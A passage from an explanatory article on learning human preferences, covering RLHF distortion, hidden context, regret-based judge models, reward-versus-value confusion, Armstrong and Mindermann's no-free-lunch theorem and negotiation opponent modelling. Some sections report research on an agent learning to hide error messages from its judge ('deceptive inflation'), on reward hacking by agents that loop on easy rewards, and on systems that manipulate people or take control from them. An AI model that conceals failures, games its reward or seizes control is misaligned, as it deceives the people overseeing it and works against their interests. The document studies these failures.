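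In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how bad this can get. They describe the fitted model as serving a "mythical user" who best explains everybody's choices. They measure distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training delivers. If each user gives one comparison and utilities run from 0 to 1, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2. With β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. The lower bound is then about 2.5, so some groups of users would get at most about 40% of the achievable average utility. For large β, the worst-case distortion of standard RLHF can be about twice this bound. It grows exponentially with β when the chatbot must also stay close to its earlier behaviour. These results describe the least favourable group of users,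 and an ordinary group may lose much less.

Asking the same person the same question several times would help. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that a developer can then recover the ranking by average utility. With their best methods, halving the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect adds only a fixed number of repetitions, whereas a simple method would need four times as many. Existing data has too few repeats. Arena, a website where users vote on which of two chatbots answered better, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were rarely repeats. The proof also assumes that each repetition is a fresh, independent judgement and that the developer knows β. People who remember their earlier answer, or who never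 make mistakes, would give the same reply each time, so asking again would add no information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested how hidden context affects reward models built from language models. They used a dataset in which half of the comparisons favor helpfulness and half favor harmlessness. They then collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

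| Reward model fitted to | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with judges on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which instruction a judge had followed, so its scores let helpfulness make up for harm. To fix this, the researchers trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when judgements conflict. When they compared answers by the bottom of the range instead of the average, one version ranked the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases, down from 32.1%, and was just as accurate on helpfulness.

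### Reward collected or quality of the decision

Most methods assume that people comparing two short clips of behaviour, such as a robot moving or a car driving, judge each clip by the sum of the reward collected within it, called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the other shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The first car collects more reward within its clip, but most people would prefer the second clip.

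They measure the quality of decisions by regret, which in a world without chance events is

regret = value of the starting position − (reward collected + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the total reward that a perfect player could collect from it. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and two clips start five steps from the goal, where the value is −5. In the first clip, the player takes two steps towards the goal, collecting −2 and ending at a position with a value of −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second, the player takes two steps away, also collecting −2 but ending at a position with a value of −7, so the regret is 4. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so a judge who considered only that would have no preference.

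Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a grid of streets. The average loss per preference was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. The regret model described the preferences better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

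Assuming partial return also leaves an ambiguity about the reward that more data cannot resolve. If two clips are equally long, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises their partial returns by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But a reward of -1 per step becomes +1, and an agent trained on the new reward would avoid the goal for as long as possible. Judgements based on regret do not have this problem, because changing which actions are best also changes which clips people prefer.

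### Means and ends

A person comparing options may choose one only for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if the person enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if the person dislikes vegetables and chose them only to be healthy.

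Standard reward learning tends to treat means as ends. Marklund and colleagues consider judges who compare single steps, taking into account where each step leads. Even with unlimited data, a learner that assumes these judges care only about immediate reward will give each situation a reward equal to its long-term value, apart from a constant. If the judges compare longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of immediate reward and long-term value.

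Rewarding progress in this way can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. Suppose an agent can earn a prize of 100 by first taking a preparatory step that costs 1, and after each prize must wait about 100 steps for the next opportunity. The best policy earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward for the preparatory step is 5 instead of −1, repeating this step forever earns 5 per step by the learned reward, while going on to the prize earns only 105 every 102 steps. The agent therefore never collects the prize, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in environments like this one, even a slight confusion of reward and value is enough to cause this failure if the prize is large and rare.

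The same thing happened in a video game in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on learned rewards to play Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues worry about a future AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A therapist that earned reward for each short success could repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming.

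*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a way to separate reward from value. The learner assumes that judges add the value of the final situation to the reward collected, and it estimates both reward and value from their comparisons. This assumption is more realistic than the one it replaces, but a judge with mistaken beliefs about cause and effect would still mislead the learner.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

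If a judge follows the Boltzmann formula and sees everything, comparisons of all possible courses of action reveal the total reward of each one, up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied judges who see only part of what happens, as when a software agent works in the background and the user reads a log.

For example, suppose that an agent tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10. A failure is worth −5 if the log contains an error message, and −6 if the agent hides the message, because the user then has to find the problem. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, an outcome worth 0. The judge therefore values an empty log at −0.6, compared with −5 for an honest error message. By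 the judge's estimates, hiding errors is worth 4.7 on average and honesty 2.5, so training favours hiding, although its true average is 2. The incentive to hide errors would disappear if the judge thought a hidden failure was more than five times as likely as no attempt.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent looks better by making the judge overestimate its performance. A judge who is too suspicious causes a different problem, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real performance to avoid being underestimated. In their example, the user dislikes long logs but doubts that a silent installation took place, so the agent learns to print every detail. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and training produces a policy that is not among the truly best ones, that policy must show at least one of these faults.

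A developer who knows what judges see and believe can only partly correct for it. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent has arranged to hide errors. The judge's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases, and the agent may still learn to hide errors. Lang and colleagues tried the correction with simulated judges in four settings where standard training had failed to find the best policy. It succeeded in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

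Judges also can't see the future. For example, a user may rate a chatbot's advice before finding out whether it works. To address this, *RLHS* (2025) trained language models on feedback given only after a simulation of the consequences. Standard training produced higher immediate satisfaction, but the models trained with hindsight did better on true utility and on the ratings users gave afterwards.

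### Why simple models often work well enough

Some violations of the assumptions barely matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model still ranks answers by average utility if the effects of hidden context on different answers are independent and follow the same distribution. Judges who are careless to varying degrees may come close to meeting this condition. The grant example doesn't meet it, because income affects how useful one particular piece of information is.

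Enough data can also make up for a poor model of the judge. In the delivery experiment, Knox and colleagues found that the regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial return model when learning from about 90 preferences or fewer. With 181 or more, both models always reached it. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons to improve the partial return model, and without that batch it did worse than driving at random.

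Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain why the wrong assumption can be nearly harmless. If judges compare decisions but the learner assumes they compare partial return, the learned "reward" measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. The best action in every situation scores 0 and the others score less, so an agent that maximises this score always takes the best action. Unlike the learned reward in the ladder example, this score gives the agent nothing to gain by waiting at the top.

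The argument depends on the scores being accurate. Suppose a series of actions returns an agent to where it began, and the scores for those actions should total 0 or less. If estimation errors make the total 0.1, the agent can keep raising its total score by repeating the loop forever. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the highest-scoring action in each situation instead of adding the scores up over time. Chatbot training already resembles this, since developers usually treat each answer as if the conversation ended there. Ignoring later turns is reasonable if judges have already considered how an answer affects the rest of the conversation.

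How much the remaining errors matter depends on how the developer uses the result. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports a test on language models that predicted the probabilities of different outcomes. Before training, the mismatch between predicted and true probabilities was 0.025, on a scale where 0 is perfect. After Bradley-Terry training, it was 0.43 in one run and 0.48 in another. The models still identified the most likely outcome in 94–95% of cases, about as often as before. The utility of decisions that relied on the old probability threshold fell from 13.2 to 10.3, but choosing a new threshold brought it back to between 13.1 and 13.4.

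## Why behaviour alone cannot rule out the opposite preferences

The methods described so far assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. The Boltzmann formula, for example, makes this assumption by requiring β to be positive. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that without any such assumption, even a complete record of someone's behaviour fits every possible reward function, including the exact opposite of the real one.

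### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p, the planner, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R), so any pair that produces this policy is compatible with the behaviour.

Every planner has a negative, which treats each reward function the way the original planner would treat its reverse:

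(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Reversing both the planner and the reward function therefore changes nothing that an observer can see:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Suppose a colleague drinks tea every morning in a canteen that serves only tea and coffee. She may prefer tea and be good at choosing what she prefers, or she may prefer coffee and always choose the drink she likes less. Watching her in other canteens wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same choice everywhere.

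An observer who uses Bayes' rule needs a prior over planners as well as over rewards. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on tea and coffee, and is 99% sure that the colleague takes the drink she prefers nine times out of ten. The remaining 1% goes to the reverse planner, which takes the preferred drink one time in ten. After one cup of tea, the probability that she prefers tea is 0.89. If she keeps choosing tea, it approaches but never exceeds 0.99, the observer's prior probability that she usually takes the drink she prefers. If the observer had given the two planners equal probability, the estimate would have stayed at 0.5 however much tea she drank.

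### Any reward function fits

The reversed pair is only one of many planner-reward pairs that fit the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also establishes that any planner able to produce the observed policy does so for some reward function.

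The theorem assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. It is a no-free-lunch theorem, a result showing that no method can succeed without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann see it as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

An assistant that doesn't know the person's reward function might at least try to limit the damage. Its regret is the best total reward it could have achieved for the person minus the total it did achieve. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever policy π an agent follows, there is a reward function for which

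regret of π ≥ ½ × (largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function)

The sign reversal explains the factor of one half. Whatever total π earns under R, it earns minus that total under −R, so these totals cancel when the two regrets are added:

regret under R + regret under −R = best possible total for R − worst possible total for R

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half the gap. For example, suppose an assistant must serve tea or coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If it always serves tea, its regret is 2 when the person prefers coffee. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever drink the person prefers, and no rule can guarantee a lower average.

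One referee for the machine learning conference NeurIPS found little new in the no-free-lunch theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), because Everitt and colleagues had already studied agents that see a corrupted version of their reward, which is mathematically nearly the same problem. The referee advised putting more emphasis on the claim that simplicity doesn't help.

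### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, gets around most no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. An observer can build the rule into the prior, typically by halving a candidate's probability for each extra bit in that program.

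The reversed pair differs from the true pair only by two minus signs, so their programs are about equally long. One program could still be a few symbols shorter, but it would not necessarily be the true pair's. A satnav can store travel times as positive numbers and pick the route with the smallest total, or store them as negative numbers and pick the route with the largest. If these numbers are read as rewards, the first design describes an agent that prefers long journeys but always picks the quickest, and it is no more complicated than the second.

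Other pairs may be even simpler than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann give three that they call degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person doesn't care what happens |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake, so copy them |
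| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else | The person is always wrong, so do something else |

A little extra code can turn a program for the person's policy into any of these degenerate pairs. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair, including the true one, also gives a program for the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and the degenerate pairs are close to as simple as possible.

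Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the true pair is well above the minimum, because it has to specify which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes and how bad those mistakes are. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes this pattern, but not the judgement that the pattern is a bias while paying more for better chocolate is not. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and a person's judgements can change after they hear an argument. Finally, thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple method for telling mistakes from preferences.

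This part of the argument is only semi-formal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take little code. They conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.

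The conjecture is the weakest step. The arguments for it show that the true pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each degenerate pair takes 100 bits more. If the true pair takes 1,010,000 bits, an observer who prefers simple explanations will practically rule it out. But if the person's behaviour results from wants and habits of thought, the shortest way to describe the policy may be to describe those wants and habits. The true pair would then take about 1,000,000 bits, fewer than any of the three degenerate pairs.

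The NeurIPS referee had a related doubt, calling it a strong assumption that the information about biases is complex even for someone who knows the policy. The referee found the assumption convincing after reading the authors' explanation. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this assumption, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one whether or not the assumption holds.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the first degenerate pair, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity also leaves the first pair, and limiting only the planner's leaves the other two. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in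 the rest.

### Why the difference matters

A critic could object that this argument would undermine Occam's razor everywhere, because one can add two cancelling reversals to any scientific theory. In his later post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains that choosing between theories with identical predictions matters in practice for preferences but not for physics. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations predict. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, and an engineer could use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI system that acted on one would do very different things from a system that acted on the other.

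A comment on the post gives the example of an AI system that infers someone would prefer to drink less coffee but can't wake up without it, and so helps them cut down. By similar reasoning, the system could infer that people want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, since they would be happy and seek more once they had.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating people and some other systems as if they had beliefs and desires, to predict what they will do. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong wants to identify people's preferences in order to satisfy them, and the description that best predicts their behaviour may be wrong for that purpose.

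A system that acts on inferred preferences may also change the behaviour from which it infers them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people a manipulative advert and infers from their purchases that they really like the product. People could have bought it because they wanted it or because the advert forced the choice on them. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that a system serving an imperfectly rational person could achieve more of the inferred reward by taking control away from them. If the inferred reward had the wrong sign, the person would lose control and also not get what they wanted.

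### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person is going wrong. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must already share some of these assumptions.

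*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) had already shown in economics that a modest assumption can be enough to reveal both a mistake and a preference. In one example, a person can bet on a fair coin. A bet on tails gives her a 45% chance of winning a dollar if tails comes up, and a bet on heads gives her a 55% chance if heads comes up. Suppose she bets on tails after seeing six heads in a row. If she wants the dollar, and wants it equally whichever side comes up, she must believe that tails is more than 55% likely. That belief is false, an example of the gambler's fallacy.

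An observer who knows her mistake can learn other things about her. If, after six heads, she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse, the observer would infer that she prefers blueberries, because she thinks tails is likelier. But she would make the same choices if she wanted to lose money, preferred huckleberries and, in both cases, chose the option she thought less likely to get her what she wanted. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that she wants the dollar and that, if she pursues money competently, she pursues fruit competently too.

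For machine learning, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly recommends collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known or people can label it. The paper cites earlier work that estimated drivers' expertise by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. Such labels add the information that the behaviour lacks, but the observer has to trust them.

In his *reward learning summary*, Armstrong suggests using people's opinions and stories about their own values, emotions and rationality. But speech is also behaviour, so asking the colleague in the canteen which drink she likes does not settle the matter. If she always acted against her own preferences, she would name the wrong drink. To learn from her answer, the observer must assume that it is at least roughly true. Armstrong adds that even then, people's values would remain partly undefined and easy to manipulate,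 so working them out is closer to defining them than to discovering them.

### Is it enough to assume that people do better than chance?

The weakest natural assumption is that people do better than chance, which means that they collect more reward than they would by acting at random. This is enough to remove the sign reversal. If a person beats chance under R, then

person's total under R > random total under R

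Switching to −R changes the sign of both totals, which reverses the inequality. The same behaviour is then worse than chance, so the observer can reject the self-defeating coffee lover. The assumption also excludes the first degenerate pair, under which everyone does exactly as well as chance, and the third, under which the person does as badly as possible. It does not exclude the second, which treats everything the person does as perfect.

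Many other reward functions survive too. If the candidates include −R whenever they include R, the assumption excludes only about half of them. Suppose an observer watches a person make ten choices, each between two options, where the preferred option is worth 1 and the other −1. There are 1,024 possible patterns of preference. Choosing at random would average 0, so any pattern under which the person chose the preferred option at least six times passes the test. The test leaves 386 patterns, including many that reverse the person's real preference in up to four choices.

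Limited reversals like these are more realistic than complete ones. Someone may be competent at most things but smoke against their own wishes, and the assumption does not settle whether a given smoker wants to smoke. An observer who assumed that the person got at least nine of the ten choices right would have only 11 patterns left, but would be mistaken about anyone who got two or more wrong.

An observer can also learn little from the assumption when a person has more than two options. If someone always picks tea over coffee and water, the observer can conclude only that the person values tea more than the average of the three. The person may still prefer coffee. For example, values of 5 for tea, 6 for coffee and −5 for water average 2, which is below the value of tea. The result depends on which options the observer lists, because adding terrible ones lowers the average and makes almost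 any choice look competent.

A comment on Armstrong's summary proposes a more flexible version. Each planner gets a score, equal to the average reward it would get if its goals were chosen at random, and the prior gives higher probability to planners with higher scores. If R and −R are equally likely as random goals, a reversed planner has minus the score of the original. With scores of 0.5 and −0.5 and a prior proportional to exp(10 × score), the competent planner is initially about 22,000 times as probable as its reverse. But the number 10 is an assumption, and a perfect planner gets the highest score, so an observer using this prior would tend to interpret mistakes as deliberate choices. A penalty for complicated reward functions would reduce this problem, though it might lead the observer to infer a simple desire for money instead of the many things people want money for.

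Even much stronger assumptions about a person's competence don't let an observer infer all of their preferences from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero over time. In general, an observer can learn only which action such a person prefers in each situation, not how they rank the others.

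A person's choices would not reveal everything about her welfare even if she were perfectly rational. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin consider someone who always shares with others when she can. She may be glad of the chance to give, or she may give only to avoid feeling guilty and would be happier without the option. Her decisions to share are the same in both cases. An assistant that took over such decisions would need to know which was true, because it would change the options she faces.

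### Reversed preferences and opposed interests

The sign reversal is between two explanations of one person's behaviour, and is not evidence about whether that person's interests conflict with anyone else's. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

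If Alice wants the money, she and Bob have opposed interests in this hand, and if she wants Bob to win, they share an interest. Her call doesn't show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer who could see the steps of her reasoning might be able to tell by checking whether her reasoning relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to know what the steps in her brain represented.

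The two-issue negotiation from the first section also shows the difference. Your weights are 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and your counterpart's are 0.2 and 0.8. Reversing the counterpart's preferences would mean that they want you to have everything, whereas the opposite model assumes that they want everything for themselves and have the same priorities as you:

| Deal | Counterpart's real utility | Reversed preferences | Opposite model |
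|---|---|---|---|
| The counterpart takes everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| You take all of A, the counterpart takes all of B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| You take everything | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A negotiator can safely reject the reversed preferences by assuming that the counterpart is not bargaining to lose. To find out whether the opposite model is right, the negotiator has to learn how the counterpart weighs A against B.

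## Learning a counterpart's preferences from its offers

A negotiator can study a counterpart's offers to work out how it weighs A against B. Researchers have written programs that do this since about 1997, and *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys the methods.

In the standard setting, two programs take turns proposing complete deals until one accepts or time runs out. Both have access to the issues and their possible values, but each has access only to its own utility function, which is usually additive. If time runs out, each gets whatever it would have had without a deal. Without a deadline, a negotiator could learn the other side's preferences by trying a huge number of proposals. Programs can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute. People may exchange only about ten, though they can make up for this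 by talking.

A negotiator can use an estimate of the counterpart's preferences without accepting less for itself. In the negotiation over A and B, you get 0.8 from taking all of A and none of B, and the same from taking three quarters of A and all of B. The counterpart, whose weights are 0.2 and 0.8, gets 0.8 from the first deal and only 0.05 from the second. If you know its weights, you will propose the first. If it had the same weights as you, it would get 0.2 from either deal, and knowing them would not help you choose. Many agents decide how much utility to ask for, list the deals that would provide it, and propose the one that seems best for the counterpart.

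Offers are difficult to interpret because negotiators usually start high and then concede. A popular family of bidding strategies sets a target utility according to the time alone:

target = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (1 − t^(1/e))

Here t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and e sets how early the negotiator concedes. With a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, a negotiator halfway to the deadline aims for 0.97 if e = 0.2, for 0.5 if e = 1, and for 0.29 if e = 2. Someone who sees an offer at that moment doesn't know which of these values the negotiator was aiming for.

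### Bayesian learning over candidate profiles

*Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) applies Bayes' rule to learning a counterpart's preferences from its offers. The program starts with a list of candidate profiles, each a complete guess at the counterpart's additive utility function.

A profile ranks the issues by importance and turns the ranks into weights. With n issues, the issue of rank r gets a weight of 2r / (n(n + 1)), where rank 1 is the least important. Three issues therefore have weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, in some order. The profile also gives each issue a utility function with one of three shapes. Utility can fall steadily as the value rises, as with price for a buyer, or rise steadily, as with price for a seller. It can also peak somewhere in between, as it might for the quantity of goods.

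To calculate a likelihood, the program needs to know how much utility the counterpart was aiming for. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that it concedes over time. In their calculations, the target in round t is 1 − 0.05t, so the counterpart aims for 0.95 in round 1 and 0.5 in round 10. A profile gains probability if the offer's utility under that profile is close to the target:

P(offer | profile) ∝ exp(−(utility of the offer under the profile − target)² / (2σ²))

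The parameter σ sets how much the real utility may differ from the target. A small σ makes the program learn faster, but Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too much certainty about the counterpart's tactics can lead to wrong results. After each offer, the program updates the probability of every profile. It then evaluates its possible replies by their average utility for the counterpart across all the profiles. This averaging also lets it approximate shapes that are not on the list.

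Suppose you apply this method to A and B with two candidate profiles, the counterpart's true weights (0.2 for A and 0.8 for B) and your own (0.8 for A and 0.2 for B). You give them even odds and set σ to 0.3. If the counterpart first asks for everything, you learn nothing about its weights, because that deal is worth 1 to it under both profiles. It then proposes that you take A and it takes B, which is worth 0.8 to it under the true profile and 0.2 under the other.

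| Assumed target | Relative likelihood under weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Relative likelihood under weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Posterior for the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.12 |

The offer is the same in every row, so what you infer from it depends on the target you assume. With Hindriks and Tykhonov's formula, the target is 0.8 in round 4 and 0.2 in round 16, and you would draw opposite conclusions from the same offer. The wrong conclusion here is that the counterpart's preferences are opposed to yours, so a mistake about how fast the counterpart concedes can hide a trade that would suit both of you.

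More offers may not correct the mistake. Suppose the counterpart makes this proposal in every round from round 1. By round 10 you are practically certain of the true weights. The assumed target then falls below 0.5, and each repeated offer counts as evidence against those weights. After round 19 you are back at even odds, and after round 20 you give the wrong profile a probability of 97%.

The method worked well in Hindriks and Tykhonov's own tests, in which every agent faced the same counterpart. One test was a service contract with four issues and 810,000 possible deals. The two sides had opposite preferences on every issue, but the Bayesian agent reached a deal worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to the counterpart. An agent that considered only its own utility when conceding got 0.64 and left the counterpart with 0.56. An older strategy, which looks for deals similar to the counterpart's last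 offer, did nearly as well, with 0.78 and 0.77. It used background knowledge about which values are similar but treated all the issues as equally important to the counterpart.

The list of profiles soon becomes too long, because ten issues have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, even before counting the shapes. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore added a faster version that learns each weight and each shape separately, while treating its current estimates of the others as correct. The faster version performed about as well as the older strategy on a problem with ten issues. Without background knowledge, it sometimes made an offer that was worse for both sides than one of its earlier offers.

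### Counting values and measuring concessions

A frequency model counts how often the counterpart asks for each value and how often it changes its position on each issue, without assuming a target. Suppose a car buyer makes ten offers, asking for a red car in eight and a blue one in two. The buyer changes the colour once and the delivery date seven times. Under a frequency model, these counts imply that the buyer prefers red to blue and cares more about colour than about delivery.

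The counts can still mislead if the counterpart concedes in an unexpected way. If it keeps B and gives up A in ten small steps, a frequency model correctly infers that B matters more. But if it gives up all of A at once and then concedes on B in ten small steps, A has changed only once, so the model wrongly infers that A matters more.

Other methods measure the size of each concession. Coehoorn and Jennings noted in *Learning an Opponent's Preferences to Make Effective Multi-Issue Negotiation Trade-Offs* (2004) that the meaning of a concession's size depends on when the concession is made. A small concession early on may indicate that an issue is important to the counterpart, but so may a large one near the deadline, because the counterpart could be making a last concession on that issue to save the deal.

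Coehoorn and Jennings use past negotiations to estimate how much weight a counterpart gives an issue from the size and timing of a change in its offer. Each past case records the size of a change and the weight of the issue. The program puts a small bell curve around each case and adds the curves together, a technique known as kernel density estimation. It then uses the combined curve to calculate the average weight for the change just observed. If past counterparts that moved by 7% in round 5 mostly had weights near 0.4, the estimate will be near 0.4.

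The past cases have to include the weights, which offers alone don't reveal. Coehoorn and Jennings used simulated counterparts whose weights they knew. They chose the technique partly because it needs no formula linking concessions to weights. But Baarslag and colleagues point out in their 2015 survey that it still assumes a counterpart whose concessions depend on time. This assumption comes from the training data instead of a formula, and Baarslag and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for unknown counterparts in unfamiliar negotiations.

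The estimates don't have to be very accurate to be useful. Coehoorn and Jennings had a simulated buyer look for a reply that was worth as much to itself as its last offer but better for the seller. Late in the negotiation, the reply was worth 0.83 to the seller if the buyer knew the true weights the seller gave to the issues, between 0.80 and 0.83 if it used learned weights, and 0.71 if it used random ones. Early on, the buyer had fewer equally good replies to choose from, and the learned weights did no better than random ones. In a separate test, errors of up to 0.1 in each weight made no significant difference, even when they changed the issues' order of importance.

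### When modelling the counterpart pays

Whichever method a program uses, it has to assume something about how the counterpart bids. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, found four such assumptions in agents from an annual competition for negotiation software:

| Assumption | Which methods use it | A counterpart that would violate it |
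|---|---|---|
| Concessions follow a particular function of time | Bayesian models | One that repeats the same offer for most of the negotiation |
| The first offer is the counterpart's favourite deal | Some frequency models, and the faster Bayesian version | One that opens with a random offer |
| Issues that change more often matter less | Most frequency models | One that gives up an unimportant issue all at once |
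| Preferred values appear in more offers | Most frequency models | One that keeps offering a value it dislikes because it thinks you want it |

The models also assumed additive utilities, which the rules of the competition guaranteed.

Agents that ignored the other side's preferences had won the competition, so it was unclear whether modelling those preferences helped. Baarslag and colleagues took the models out of the competing agents and combined each one with the same four bidding strategies, which differed only in how fast they conceded. These agents played 17,920 matches against eight counterparts in seven scenarios, each with between 27 and 188,160 possible deals. Some matches had a time limit of three minutes, so an agent with a slow model could make fewer offers. In the others, the clock stopped while the agents were calculating.

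| Model of the counterpart | Average utility with a time limit | Average utility when the clock stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| None | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster version (Bayesian) | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

Modelling the counterpart's preferences improved results on average. With a time limit, the best model achieved about 84% of the gain from perfect knowledge of those preferences, but even perfect knowledge added less than 0.02 on average. That gain was 0.041 in the scenario with the most possible deals and almost zero in the three with the fewest. Modelling helped most where a typical deal was far from efficient, because an agent without a model was then unlikely to find a good deal by luck.

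The benefit also depended on the counterpart. The HardHeaded model added 0.05 against one tough competitor but almost nothing against counterparts that conceded quickly. It added nothing against the agent it came from. Baarslag and colleagues think this was because that agent already modelled the other side well enough to propose efficient deals itself.

A slow or mistaken model could be worse than none. The Smith model performed best without a time limit, but with one it allowed only about 4,700 rounds per match, compared with 7,400 for an agent without a model. Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster version had its worst result, a loss of 0.05, against a counterpart that went through every possible deal from its favourite to its least favourite. This counterpart concedes very regularly, but the amount it gives up each time depends on how many deals there are. The model assumed a constant amount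 per round, and this mismatch probably explains the loss. The HardHeaded model gained slightly against the same counterpart.

The frequency models also performed well against a counterpart that made random offers. They correctly estimated that it liked all the deals it had proposed about equally. The Bayesian models were still fitting a pattern of concession to its offers, and they performed worse than using no model at all.

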